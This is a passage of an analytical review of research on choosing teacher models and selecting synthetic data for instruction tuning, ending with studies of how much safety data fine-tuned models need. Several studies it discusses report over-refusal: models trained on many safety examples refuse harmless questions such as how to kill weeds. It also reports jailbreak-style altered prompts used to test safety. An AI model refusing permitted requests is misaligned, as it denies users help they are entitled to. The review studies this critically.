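Surprisingly, new code examples from Llama-3.1-8B recovered 55.7% of the gap, while those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 23.4%, even though Claude solves far more programming problems. Examples from the largest Llama model recovered the least.

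Rewriting, as Evol-Instruct does, gave the smallest gains. Five of the 18 teacher-subject combinations had a negative PGR, the lowest being −21.8 for Llama-3.1-70B in mathematics. Only Claude had clearly positive results in all three subjects. PGR compares the student with the base model, not with a student trained on the original examples. A negative value therefore doesn't show that rewriting made the data worse, because training on the originals may also have hurt the student.

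Some of the smaller differences in the table may mean little, partly because Kim and colleagues trained with a single random seed. PGR also fell by about 4 points on average when they replaced their carefully developed prompts with ones written in under ten minutes. Three of the averages for new examples lie between 24.1 and 25.3, so their order could easily change with the wording of the prompt.

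### Whether good solvers make good teachers

Kim and colleagues used linear regression to test whether models that are better at solving problems are also better teachers. $R^2$, the share of the variation in PGR that a straight line accounts for, was either below 0.1 or not statistically significant, depending on whether they used each teacher's average or all 54 individual results.

With only six teachers, a non-significant result is weak evidence that no link exists. In the published averages, the correlation between a teacher's own score and its overall PGR is about 0.5 ($R^2$ of about 0.24), and leaving out Llama-3.1-8B raises it to about 0.8. It is safer to conclude that problem-solving ability is a poor guide to which teacher will work best for a particular job, though teachers that solve more problems may still be somewhat better on average.

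Kim and colleagues then looked for properties of the data that predict gains. They measured the difficulty of the instructions, the quality of the answers, the diversity of both, and how improbable the answers were for the student. Because these measures are correlated, the researchers used principal component analysis to replace them with a few uncorrelated combinations.

Kim and colleagues report that five principal components explain 93.4% of the variance in PGR. That figure seems instead to show how well the components summarise the only nine measurements used to build them. When they used the five components to predict PGR, $R^2$ was 0.325. Fitting five coefficients raises $R^2$ even if the components are useless, and with 54 results the usual correction lowers it to about 0.25.

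The 54 results also come from only six teachers, and the analysis wasn't tested on any others. Some of the fit may reflect differences between the nine settings, such as the generally poor results of rewriting, and those differences wouldn't help anyone choose a teacher within a setting. The analysis gives some reason to think that the properties of the data matter more than the teacher's reputation, but a developer couldn't rely on it as a formula.

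### Do the judge's scores rank the teachers correctly?

There is a more direct check. Kim and colleagues published the average scores that GPT-4o, as an LLM judge, gave to each dataset for difficulty and quality. One can rank the six teachers by these scores and compare the order with their ranking by PGR. Spearman's rank correlation does this with

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a teacher's two ranks and $n$ is the number of teachers. It is 1 if the orders agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Calculated from the published figures for new examples, the correlations are as follows.

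| Subject | Difficulty of instructions and PGR | Quality of answers and PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.60 | 0.77 |
| Code | −0.37 | −0.31 |
| Instruction following | 0.14 | 0.94 |

With six teachers, only the value of 0.94 would be significant. Still, there is no sign that better teachers had higher difficulty scores, and in two subjects they tended to have lower ones. In code, Claude's examples had the highest scores for both difficulty and quality (4.03 out of 5 for both). Llama-3.1-8B's answers scored only 2.51 for quality, yet its data were more than twice as useful as Claude's.

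The quality score predicted student performance better in mathematics and almost perfectly in instruction following. But the instruction-following tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, also use LLM judges, which may favor the same kinds of answers as GPT-4o. The correlation between quality score and student performance also depends on which model assigns the scores. In code, it changes from −0.31 to 0.37 when GPT-4o is replaced by Prometheus 2, an open model trained to assess answers.

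### Larger teachers and smaller students

Some strong teachers may do poorly because the student can't make use of their answers. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, using 20 teachers and five students with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. They kept the 100,000 instructions fixed and changed only the answers.

Within a family of models, the largest was often not the best teacher. Students trained on answers from Gemma-2-9B did better than those trained on answers from Gemma-2-27B in almost every case, and Llama-3.1-70B was a better teacher than Llama-3.1-405B. Qwen2.5-72B was one of the two best teachers overall, so smaller models weren't always better. Students also tended to do better with a teacher from their own family.

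Xu and colleagues compared the open models with GPT-4 as sources of answers to a second set of instructions. A 4-billion-parameter student averaged 5.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard when trained on GPT-4's answers, 14.9 on Gemma-2-9B's and 16.2 on Qwen2.5-72B's. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 did badly because it wrote shorter answers, which the judge rated lower, in which case much of the gap is due to style.

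Human raters can be misled in a similar way. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs. Crowdworkers rated the models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but on targeted benchmarks the models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without becoming much more accurate. A rater who responds to that style would have given high quality scores to both the training data and the trained models.

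### Adding the student to the score

Xu and colleagues proposed a score that takes the student into account, which they call the compatibility-adjusted reward (CAR):

$$\text{CAR}(D, \theta) = \frac{r(D)}{1 + \beta L(D, \theta)}.$$

Here $r(D)$ is the average score that a reward model gives to the teacher's answers, and $L(D, \theta)$ is the student's average loss on them before training. They set $\beta$, the weight of the loss, to 3. Suppose teacher A's answers have an average reward of 20 and a loss of 1.0, and teacher B's have a reward of 16 and a loss of 0.6. A's CAR is 20/4 = 5.0 and B's is 16/2.8 = 5.7, so CAR ranks B higher even though A's answers have the higher average reward.

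They ranked the teachers by several scores and compared each ranking with the results after training. The table gives the average rank correlation over the five students.

| Score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| CAR | 0.89 |
| Reward model used in CAR, on its own | 0.87 |
| Two other reward models | 0.80 and 0.57 |
| Instruction-following difficulty (IFD), measured with the student | 0.84 |
| Length of the answers | 0.59 |
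| Perplexity, measured with the student | 0.43 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is high when a model assigns a text low probability. IFD divides the perplexity of an answer given its instruction by the perplexity of the answer alone, so a high value means the instruction does little to help the model predict the answer.

Xu and colleagues conclude that existing scores are inadequate because they ignore compatibility with the student. Their results don't support this very strongly. CAR did best for four of the five students, but for the fifth, Llama-3.2-3B, the reward model that CAR uses did slightly better without the compatibility adjustment. On average, CAR improved on that reward model by only 0.02, while the choice of reward model made a difference of 0.3. A good reward model ranked these teachers well without any information about the student, at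 least on tests where an LLM judge decides which answers are good.

A reward model that ranks teachers well may still help little in choosing among one teacher's answers. Xu and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B to generate five answers to each instruction, then trained students on the ones that a reward model scored highest or lowest. The 4-billion-parameter student averaged 13.9 with the highest-scoring answers, 13.8 with ordinary sampling and 12.0 with the lowest-scoring answers. Results for a second student were similar. The score was mainly useful for avoiding the worst answers.

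### A different teacher for each instruction

CAR selects one teacher for the whole dataset. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Find Your Optimal Teacher*, describe PerSyn, a method that selects a teacher for each instruction. An answer $y$ to instruction $x$ gets the score

$$r = (1-\alpha)\, r_q(x, y) + \alpha\, r_l(x, y, \theta),$$

where $r_q$ measures quality and $r_l$ is the average log-probability that the student gives to the tokens of the answer. Zhang and colleagues call $r_l$ learnability. They put both on a common scale before adding them, and $\alpha = 0.4$ worked best. For open-ended instructions, quality is a reward model's score. For mathematics it is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

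Comparing 20 teachers' answers to 100,000 instructions would take two million generations. PerSyn avoids most of these by having every teacher answer only 2,500 instructions. It then trains a small router model on these answers to predict which teacher would score highest on a new instruction, and only that teacher answers it.

Zhang and colleagues tested five students of up to 3 billion parameters on six benchmarks, half of them in mathematics. PerSyn's average was 0.9 to 1.8 points higher than CAR's and 2.7 to 5.6 points higher than that of the single strongest teacher. They also report larger percentages, such as a 7.5% gain over CAR on the MATH benchmark, but that gain is relative, from a score of 22.8 to 24.5.

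These results are more convincing than CAR's own because most of the benchmarks don't depend on a judge's preferences. A program can check answers to the mathematics problems and to IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with verifiable requirements. The advantage over the strongest teacher is harder to interpret because, in mathematics, that teacher wrote very long chains of thought, and students trained on them often repeated themselves without reaching an answer.

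Both parts of the score helped, but leaving out quality lowered the results more than leaving out learnability. This makes sense because the student may have nothing left to learn from an answer to which it already assigns a very high probability. A very unlikely answer may contain new knowledge, an unfamiliar style or an error, and we can't distinguish these from the loss alone. The student's log-probability seems to work best as a correction to a quality score, with most of the weight on quality.

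Zhang and colleagues also compared the router with an "oracle" that used the actual scores of all the teachers' answers. The results differed by less than 0.7 points for every student, and the router did better for two of the five, so using the actual scores gave little advantage over predicting them.

### Simple measurements of single examples

A developer who has already chosen a teacher still has to decide which examples to keep. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, published this October, compared four measurements that take no LLM judge:

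- the length of the whole example;
- the response ratio, which is the number of tokens in the answer divided by the number in the prompt;
- semantic density, which is higher when the answer contains rarer words;
- alignment, which is the similarity in meaning between the prompt and the answer according to a small embedding model (a model that represents texts as lists of numbers).

For each measurement, they sorted the examples by score and divided them into low, middle and high groups. They gave each group about the same number of tokens to make the comparison fair, since with equal numbers of examples, a group of long examples would have contained far more text. They trained a separate student on each group, using two base models (Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and two datasets (Natural Instructions and FLAN), for a total of 48 training runs.

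The response ratio was the most consistent predictor. The high-ratio group gave clearly lower perplexity on held-out examples than the other groups for both models and both datasets. Alignment looked nearly as good a predictor on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the middle alignment group did best.

Necula and colleagues found a likely reason for this. On Natural Instructions, 49% of the examples with the highest response ratios were in the high-alignment group, while on FLAN 49% were in the middle group. Alignment may have seemed useful only where it coincided with the response ratio.

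To test this, they removed the examples with high response ratios from FLAN and sorted the rest by alignment, and the middle group lost its advantage. When they instead removed the examples with high alignment and sorted the rest by response ratio, the results hardly changed. Few studies of data selection check whether one score is standing in for another, though the check is easy to copy.

It is less clear what the response ratio measures. In FLAN, a prompt that asks for a positive restaurant review has a high ratio, while one that gives a long review and asks whether it is positive has a low ratio. The median answer in the high group was 24.5 tokens long, after a prompt of 44 tokens. In the other two groups, it was 3 tokens long, after a prompt of 113.5. Answers therefore made up roughly 36% of a typical example in the high group and 3% in the others. Because students learn mainly from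 predicting answers, they had far more to learn from per token in the high group. That is a good reason to prefer high-ratio data when compute is limited, but the ratio is closer to a measure of how much answer text the students train on than of how good that text is.

The result may not carry over to Alpaca-style data. People wrote the tasks in Natural Instructions, FLAN combines existing task collections, and both contain many one-word answers. Most answers in Alpaca and Magpie data are longer, so the response ratio has fewer short answers to separate from the rest. Necula and colleagues also used only one random seed and a tenth of each dataset, and their clearest results are for perplexity. When Claude Sonnet 5 rated the students' answers to 100 held-out examples, most differences between groups were too small to distinguish from chance.

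### Selected data against random data

Comparing high-scoring data with low-scoring data can make a score look better than it is, because a developer always has the option of choosing examples at random. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, made this comparison on four datasets, including Alpaca and the Evol-Instruct data. They tried four selection methods with LLaMA-7B as the student:

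- Alpagasus keeps the examples that GPT-3.5 scores highest.
- Longest keeps the examples with the longest answers.
- Cherry keeps the examples with the highest IFD.
- DEITA scores the examples and then skips those too similar to ones it has already chosen.

Only DEITA consistently beat random selection on AlpacaEval, and its lead shrank as the selection grew from 5,000 to 10,000 examples. Cherry was the best method for choosing 5,000 examples from Dolly, a dataset written by Databricks employees, but the worst for choosing 10,000. For the larger selections, methods that did better on AlpacaEval also tended to do worse on IFEval.

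Selecting data also costs money. Diddee and Ippolito estimated that training on all of Alpaca cost about $16 in rented computing time. Scoring it cost about $13 with Alpagasus, $34 with DEITA and $111 with Cherry. For a dataset of this size, training on everything would often be cheaper.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested selection methods on much larger datasets in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*. They chose 10,000 examples from either the roughly one million in OpenHermes 2.5 or 440,000 English conversations in WildChat. All six of their main methods use the student or simple statistics instead of an outside judge. Among these, LESS selects by data influence, cross-entropy selects the examples with the highest loss, SelectIT uses the model's own ratings, and DiverseEvol and ZIP select for variety. They also made five random selections, because results can differ from one to another.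 The table gives averages over tests of reasoning, mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following.

| Selection | Llama3-8B, OpenHermes | Llama3-8B, WildChat | Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | Qwen2-7B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, range of five | 51.6–54.0 | 52.8–54.4 | 57.0–59.3 | 58.5–59.6 |
| LESS | 50.8 | 53.5 | 55.5 | 53.8 |
| IFD | 48.7 | 53.1 | 55.1 | 57.4 |
| SelectIT | 51.8 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 58.7 |
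| Cross-entropy | 47.6 | 54.1 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| DiverseEvol | 53.5 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 59.7 |
| ZIP | 52.9 | 54.6 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| Longest examples within each topic cluster | 56.2 | 55.5 | 58.2 | 58.6 |

Xia and colleagues found no method significantly better than random selection. Their statistical test seems to have pooled scores from very different benchmarks, which makes small improvements hard to detect, but a simple count leads to much the same conclusion. They tested six methods in four conditions and compared each of the 24 results with five random selections. If the methods were no different from random selection, each result would have a one in six chance of beating all five, so we would expect four such wins. There were five. The methods also did worse than all five random selections ten times, compared with the four expected by chance, so several of them were probably worse than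 random selection.

Selecting examples by extreme scores often yields unusual examples instead of useful ones. Xia and colleagues found that selecting by cross-entropy favoured simple instructions with very long answers, while selecting by IFD favoured very short instructions, with an average of 42 tokens on OpenHermes. When they grouped OpenHermes by topic and selected the examples with the highest cross-entropy from each group, results rose from 47.6 to 52.5 for Llama3-8B and from 54.0 to 57.2 for Qwen2-7B. This recovered most of the loss but didn't beat random selection, which preserves the variety of the original data. Choosing the longest examples within each group helped Llama3-8B but not Qwen2-7B.

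### The method that beat random selection

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, reached a more favourable result for one method. They tested nine selection methods on seven benchmarks, using a pool of 5.8 million examples that contained everything considered for Tülu 2, an open model. The student in the main experiments was Llama 2 7B.

The successful method, RDS+, needs a few dozen to a few hundred sample questions with answers, called queries. It runs the student on every query and every example in the pool, and represents each text as a weighted average of the student's internal activations. It then goes through the queries in turn, each time adding the example most similar to that query, until it has enough examples. The score therefore measures similarity to the intended tasks, not difficulty or quality.

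The table gives average results when Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 examples separately for each benchmark. They didn't run LESS on the full pool because it would have taken too much compute.

| Method | From 200,000 examples | From 5.8 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run |
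| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

When the pool grew from 200,000 to 5.8 million examples, RDS+ improved while the perplexity and IFD selections got worse. Goodhart's law may explain the decline, since taking the top 10,000 from the larger pool is a much stricter selection. For RDS+, a larger pool contains better matches to the target tasks.

The contrast with Xia and colleagues' results has more to do with the information given to the selection methods than with scale, since both studies used large pools. RDS+ receives examples of what the developer wants the student to do, usually from the development sets of the same benchmarks. Xia and colleagues wanted a general assistant and gave their methods no such examples. These examples also matter for LESS, which normally measures influence on the target task. In that form, it beat random selection by 2 points in the smaller pool. When Xia and colleagues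 instead measured influence on 1,000 randomly chosen training examples, LESS scored below all five random selections in three of four conditions.

RDS+ also worked when Ivison and colleagues used it to select one dataset for all seven benchmarks. With 326,000 selected examples, the student averaged 50.9, about the same as when trained on the whole pool, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection. However, running the student over millions of examples takes so much compute that the method became worthwhile only at around this dataset size. For a smaller dataset, training on more randomly chosen examples would have been a better use of that compute.

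The advantage depends on the queries. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the benchmark questions with prompts from Arena-Hard, the student still averaged 50.4, but with queries from WildChat it averaged 47.8, hardly better than with random selection. They repeated the test with a newer student, Llama 3.1 8B, and the Tülu 3 data pool. Benchmark queries gave an average of 76.1, balanced random selection 74.7, and Arena-Hard queries only 67.3. The student trained with Arena-Hard queries had the highest AlpacaEval score of the three, 84.5, but scored 49.4 on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, compared with 68.8 for the student trained on randomly selected data.

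## Do generated instructions cover the failures that matter?

Even a method like RDS+ can't select a kind of task that is missing from its pool. The pool is most likely to lack rare kinds of request, including some that developers worry about most, such as harmful requests and questions with false premises.

### The arithmetic of rare cases

Suppose a teacher proposes a certain kind of task with probability $p$ in each sample, independently of the others. A set of $n$ samples then contains $np$ examples of it on average, and the probability that it contains none is

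$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

If the teacher generates a kind of task once in 50,000 samples, a set of 52,000, about the size of Alpaca, contains 1.04 examples of it on average. There is about a 35% chance that the set has no examples and about a 37% chance that it has exactly one. If there are 1,000 kinds of task this rare, which together make up only 2% of the teacher's output, about 350 of them will be missing from the set.

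More sampling helps only slowly, since it takes about 150,000 samples to have a 95% chance of getting at least one example, and about 25 million to get 500. A developer who knows about the gap can prompt the teacher for such tasks, so the problem is worst for kinds of task nobody has thought of, and for some of these $p$ may be zero.

A novelty filter such as ROUGE-L doesn't change what the teacher proposes. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the teacher proposes kind $k$, and $a_k$ the share of those proposals that pass the filter. The share of kind $k$ in the filtered pool is

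$$q_k = \frac{p_k a_k}{\sum_j p_j a_j}.$$

If $p_k$ is zero, so is $q_k$. If the filter keeps a fifth of all proposals but every proposal of a rare kind, that kind becomes five times as common in the pool. But the teacher must then write 260,000 proposals to fill 52,000 places. The extra sampling produces the additional rare examples, and the filter only removes repeats.

The filter can also remove rare examples. "Explain why the Moon is smaller than the Earth" and "Explain why the Moon is larger than the Earth" share eight of their nine words in order, so their ROUGE-L score is 0.89. If the first is already in the pool, the filter rejects the second, although only the second trains the student to object to a false premise.

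Making instructions harder doesn't add the missing cases either. Evol-Instruct mostly keeps the original subject, so a pool of questions without false premises becomes a larger pool of harder questions, still without false premises. Even when the prompt calls for a rarer subject, that subject comes from the teacher model.

### Labelling what the data contain

A developer needs a description of the data to look for gaps in it. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made one in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* while building Infinity Instruct Subject, a dataset of about 1.5 million instructions. They pooled roughly 7 million examples from public datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct label each one with the knowledge and skills it requires. They then merged labels with similar meanings and dropped those that occurred fewer than 100 times, which left 21,378 labels.

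Dropping rare labels removes noise, but in a pool of 7 million it also removes any label rarer than about one in 70,000. The description is therefore least complete for rare cases, which are the most likely to be missing.

Du and colleagues chose about 1.2 million seeds from the pool. They favoured instructions that had a rare label or more than four labels, and those on which Llama-2-7B had a very high loss or improved little with training. A strong model rewrote the seeds with Evol-Instruct. A fine-tuned model then answered test questions that had reference answers, and the strong model identified what was wrong with its answers and wrote new questions about those weaknesses. But the test questions came from the same distribution as the seeds, so this diagnosis would probably miss weaknesses on tasks the seeds lacked.

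Llama-3-8B scored 36.2 on AlpacaEval 2 after training on the full dataset, compared with 22.9 for Meta's own instruction-tuned version, 8.5 for Evol-Instruct data and 7.2 for Self-Instruct data. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model scored 28.1, compared with 20.9 for its official version. These gains are large but don't isolate the effect of coverage. The scores for the other datasets match those published in *Magpie*, and those datasets were much smaller and had answers from older teacher models. The main results also include no student trained without the diagnosed examples, so the value of that step is unknown.

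A second experiment is more informative because it holds the amount of data fixed. Du and colleagues placed the instructions on a two-dimensional map of meaning, divided it into 200 by 200 cells, and measured coverage as the logarithm of the number of occupied cells. Their measure of depth combined the number of labels with the base model's loss. They trained Llama-3-8B on different subsets of 20,000 instructions each, and its scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard rose with both measures. The scores tracked coverage more closely, so they suggest that coverage may matter more than depth at this size.

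That supports broad data, but occupied cells measure only how widely the instructions spread over subjects. On a related measure of how evenly the instructions fill the map, Infinity Instruct Subject scored 5.02, Magpie scored 4.98 and a set of real chatbot conversations scored 4.65. Real requests cluster around common subjects, so a dataset can be more evenly spread than real use and still omit some requests that the student model fails on.

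### Instructions from real documents and imagined users

A teacher model that starts from outside text doesn't have to supply every subject itself. In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC* (2025), Zhu, Xu and colleagues use this idea in a method called attributed grounding. They observe that a person's request usually depends on some background knowledge, the kind of user and the reason for asking.

The method started with 29,000 demanding instructions that people had written. For each one, Llama-3-70B-Instruct was given a related web page and described a user who might have read it and asked the question. These served as worked examples for the reverse process, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct took a new document, generated a user and a motive, and then wrote that user's request. Given a medical abstract about thyroid nodules, for example, it described a researcher developing a diagnostic tool and wrote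 a question about testing cell samples for several mutations at once.

The resulting dataset, SynthQuestions, has a million instructions. To test the method, Zhu and colleagues trained students on 100,000 instructions from each of four versions:

| Source of the instructions | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Web, mathematics and code documents | 15.6 | 58.3 |
| Web documents only | 15.5 | 50.3 |
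| No documents, related human instructions as examples | 10.9 | 45.3 |
| No documents, random human instructions as examples | 10.6 | 43.8 |

Grounding in web documents alone added about 5 points on each test over the better ungrounded version, even though a larger model wrote the ungrounded instructions. Filtering may explain some of the gap, since the grounded instructions had passed a quality filter and the description of the ungrounded versions doesn't mention one.

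In the first two rows, the GSM8K score fell by 8 points without the mathematics and code documents, while the AlpacaEval score hardly changed. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have concluded that those documents were unnecessary. Even a very large collection of web text didn't contain enough of this kind of task until someone deliberately added more.

### Answers from several teachers

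Using more than one teacher can also add variety. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, trained Llama 3.1 models on Dolly's questions, with answers from one model, four models or people. Because the questions stayed the same, the experiment tests how varied the answers should be but can't show whether the instructions cover enough.

Using several teachers instead of one made the trained models' output less uniform. The average perplexity of the fine-tuned models' answers, computed with the original 8-billion-parameter Llama model, was 1.26 after training on one source, 1.38 after training on four sources and 2.68 after training on human answers. The original model's own answers had a perplexity of 1.30.

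The effect on safety was mixed. Schaffelder and Gatt gave the models harmful requests combined with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, and had an LLM judge score the answers for harmfulness and quality. Across the four versions of the 8B model, about 39% of answers scored high on both. The single-source version produced 36% of these dangerous answers, compared with the 25% expected if each version had produced an equal share.

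A 70B student seemed safer with several small teachers than with one, but it gave dangerous answers more often as the teachers in the mixture got larger. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models with different safety rules may give the student conflicting signals. The judge was also a Llama model, and they didn't check a sample of its scores against human ratings. These results give little reason to expect a mixture of teachers to fill gaps in safety by itself.

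### How few safety examples changed an Alpaca-style model

Safety is a useful test of coverage because the missing behaviour is easy to name. A student model needs examples of harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, and ordinary pipelines tend to remove these. For instance, Evol-Instruct's filter for short answers containing "sorry" would discard many refusals.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of putting safety examples back into instruction data. They started with questions that people wrote to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. GPT-3.5 rephrased 2,000 of these as instructions and wrote safe answers, mostly refusals, which the researchers reviewed. They then trained LLaMA 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and between zero and 2,000 safety examples.

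When a model was trained without safety examples, 44 of its first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 100 safety examples reduced the average harmfulness score, and adding 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. A teacher model that wrote a malicious instruction once in 50,000 samples would have needed about 25 million samples to produce 500. A developer who knew they were missing could add that many in an afternoon.

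Adding safety examples had little effect on general ability. The model won 30.2% of its AlpacaEval comparisons when trained without safety examples, 34.2% with 500 and 33.0% with 2,000, and these differences are within the margin of error. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, another open model, gave similar results.

With 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the training data, the model refused more than half of 50 harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, such as questions about killing weeds. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless questions with alarming words. If so, the safety data also had a gap, and adding more examples of the same kind made the resulting failure worse.

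These students were 2023 base models with no prior safety training. Developers now usually start from a chat model that already refuses most harmful requests, so they need to preserve that behaviour during further training.

### Harmless data can weaken safety training

Training a chat model on ordinary instructions can make it less safe even if nothing in the data is harmful. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, trained three chat models on four harmless datasets. They then asked the models 5,000 harmful questions directly and another 5,000 altered to defeat safety training. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from Llama-3.

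| Training data | Direct questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 36.7 |
| Singapore culture | 4.1 | 29.0 |
| Medicine | 15.3 | 95.8 |
| Medicine, reformatted answers | 4.5 | 70.3 |
| Python code | 4.3 | 73.4 |
| Python code, reformatted answers | 2.7 | 36.7 |
| Science and mathematics | 3.7 | 57.3 |
| Science and mathematics, reformatted answers | 1.5 | 32.2 |

The damage appeared mostly on altered questions, so a test with only direct questions would have missed much of it. The medical data were the most harmful, while the data on Singapore culture did no damage to this model.

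Missing topics can't explain the whole pattern. The reformatted datasets have the same questions and nearly the same content, but present the answers as clearly structured lists. Across all three models, reformatting reduced the rate of unsafe answers in 17 of 18 comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did the reformatting, so some of its caution may also have entered the text.

Small differences in the wording of answers also mattered. Thousands of answers in the Singapore dataset contain phrases such as "as an AI". With a version of the dataset whose answers were restructured to resemble the medical ones, Llama-3 gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of direct questions when these phrases were present and 39.3% when they were absent. Li and colleagues think that such phrases evoke the identity the model learned in safety training. A table of topics would be the same with or without the phrases.

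### Choosing examples the model lacks

A developer who adds safety examples has to choose which ones. In *DataRx* (August 2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared harmful requests that a chat model already refused with ones it answered. They paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal, so the responses couldn't account for any difference. Training on the requests the model had answered protected all three tested models better. This is good evidence that covering a student model's failures helps more than repeating what it already does.

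The DataRx method replaces this two-way split with a score. It uses the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes while processing a text. From 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers, it calculates an average activation of each type at every layer. For a request $x$ with answer $y$, the refusal score is

$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h_l, c_l^{\text{refuse}}) - \cos(h_l, c_l^{\text{comply}})\right],$$

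where $L$ is the number of layers, $h_l$ the activation at layer $l$, and $c_l^{\text{refuse}}$ and $c_l^{\text{comply}}$ the two averages. The cosine is close to 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. An example's value is then the difference between the refusal in the safety dataset and the model's own answer:

$$R(x, y_{\text{safe}}) - R(x, y_{\text{own}}).$$

Suppose the refusals to two requests both score 0.30. The model already refuses the first request, and its own answer scores 0.25, so the example is worth 0.05 (0.30 − 0.25). The model complies with the second request, and its answer scores −0.10, so DataRx picks this example because it is worth 0.40 (0.30 − (−0.10)).

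Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on seven tasks, including mathematics, code and translation, with one safety example per 100 task examples. The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests that led to an unsafe answer, for safety examples from two public datasets. "Balanced" means the safety examples were spread evenly over categories of harm.

| Safety examples | Llama 3, BeaverTails | Llama 3, Aegis | Qwen2.5, BeaverTails | Qwen2.5, Aegis | Mistral, BeaverTails | Mistral, Aegis |
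|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 20.2 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| Random | 59.2 | 7.5 | 50.1 | 13.8 | 88.3 | 37.8 |
| Balanced | 27.9 | 6.0 | 22.7 | 5.7 | 71.7 | 32.9 |
| DataRx | 13.7 | 4.3 | 12.3 | 4.6 | 62.4 | 30.0 |

*DataRx* lowered Llama 3's rate of unsafe responses by 6.5 points compared with adding no safety examples. Its abstract emphasises a larger fall, from 59.2% to 13.7%, but that is relative to adding random examples from BeaverTails. Those made the model far less safe than adding none, probably because the dataset is noisy.

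The comparison with balanced selection is better evidence about coverage, because both methods use only harmful requests with refusals. DataRx did better in all six columns, by 1 to 14 points, so finding the requests on which the model was weak was more effective than spreading examples over every category of harm. In a further test that supports this, Zhang and colleagues ignored the model's own answers and ranked examples only by $R(x, y_{\text{safe}})$, and the results were worse in all six combinations of model and dataset.

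The method can only choose from harmful requests that someone has already collected. Safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests, the same trade-off that Bianchi and colleagues found in 2023. The rates in the table don't reflect this trade-off.

### Losing safety or losing the ability to answer

A model that can no longer write coherent answers may look unsafe to an automatic judge. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (June 2026) argue that researchers often choose training settings arbitrarily and then measure safety in models that nobody would use. They recommend choosing settings that give good performance on the intended task and measuring the safety of the resulting models.

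One study trained four chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts. The rate of harmful answers generally rose in the first one or two passes over the data, then fell while accuracy on the task continued to improve. By the last pass, both 8B models were about as safe as before training. A study that stopped after one pass would have reported a loss of safety that further training might have reversed.

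Some of the largest apparent losses in safety came from training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers. After this training, the most accurate version of a 4B Qwen model had a harmful-answer rate of 48.7%, up from 27.0%. But models trained on ARC often replied to harmful prompts with a single letter, and the judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. When the same model was trained on maths problems with written solutions, its rate fell to 8.5%.

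The choice of test could reverse the conclusion. An 8B Llama model trained on GSM8K was safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting a measure of coherence with safety scores.

Their findings weaken the DataRx results somewhat. Zhang and colleagues used the same judge, trained for a single pass at a high learning rate, and included three multiple-choice tasks. But DataRx's advantage doesn't depend on those tasks. After Llama 3 was trained on GSM8K, which calls for written solutions, the rate of unsafe answers was 31.0% with no safety examples, 46.0% with balanced BeaverTails examples and 18.7% with DataRx. Li and colleagues' results are also harder to dismiss as a product of bad training settings, because they kept the version of each model with the lowest loss on held-out task data.

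### Generalisation or coverage

Researchers who trust broad data can reply that a student model doesn't need an example of every failure. If it did, instruction tuning would hardly work, since users constantly ask for things that no dataset contains. GPT-3 trained with Self-Instruct improved greatly on benchmark tasks it had not seen. A few hundred safety examples made LLaMA safer on test sets from several other sources, including one about everyday physical dangers, even though so few examples can't have covered every harmful request.

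The same experiments show that models can generalise too little or too much from safety examples. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on harmful questions and others on the same requests rephrased as instructions. The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often, even though the subjects were the same. A mixture of both forms worked about as well as instructions alone. A model that refuses to discuss weedkiller has generalised too far, because it is refusing harmless requests.

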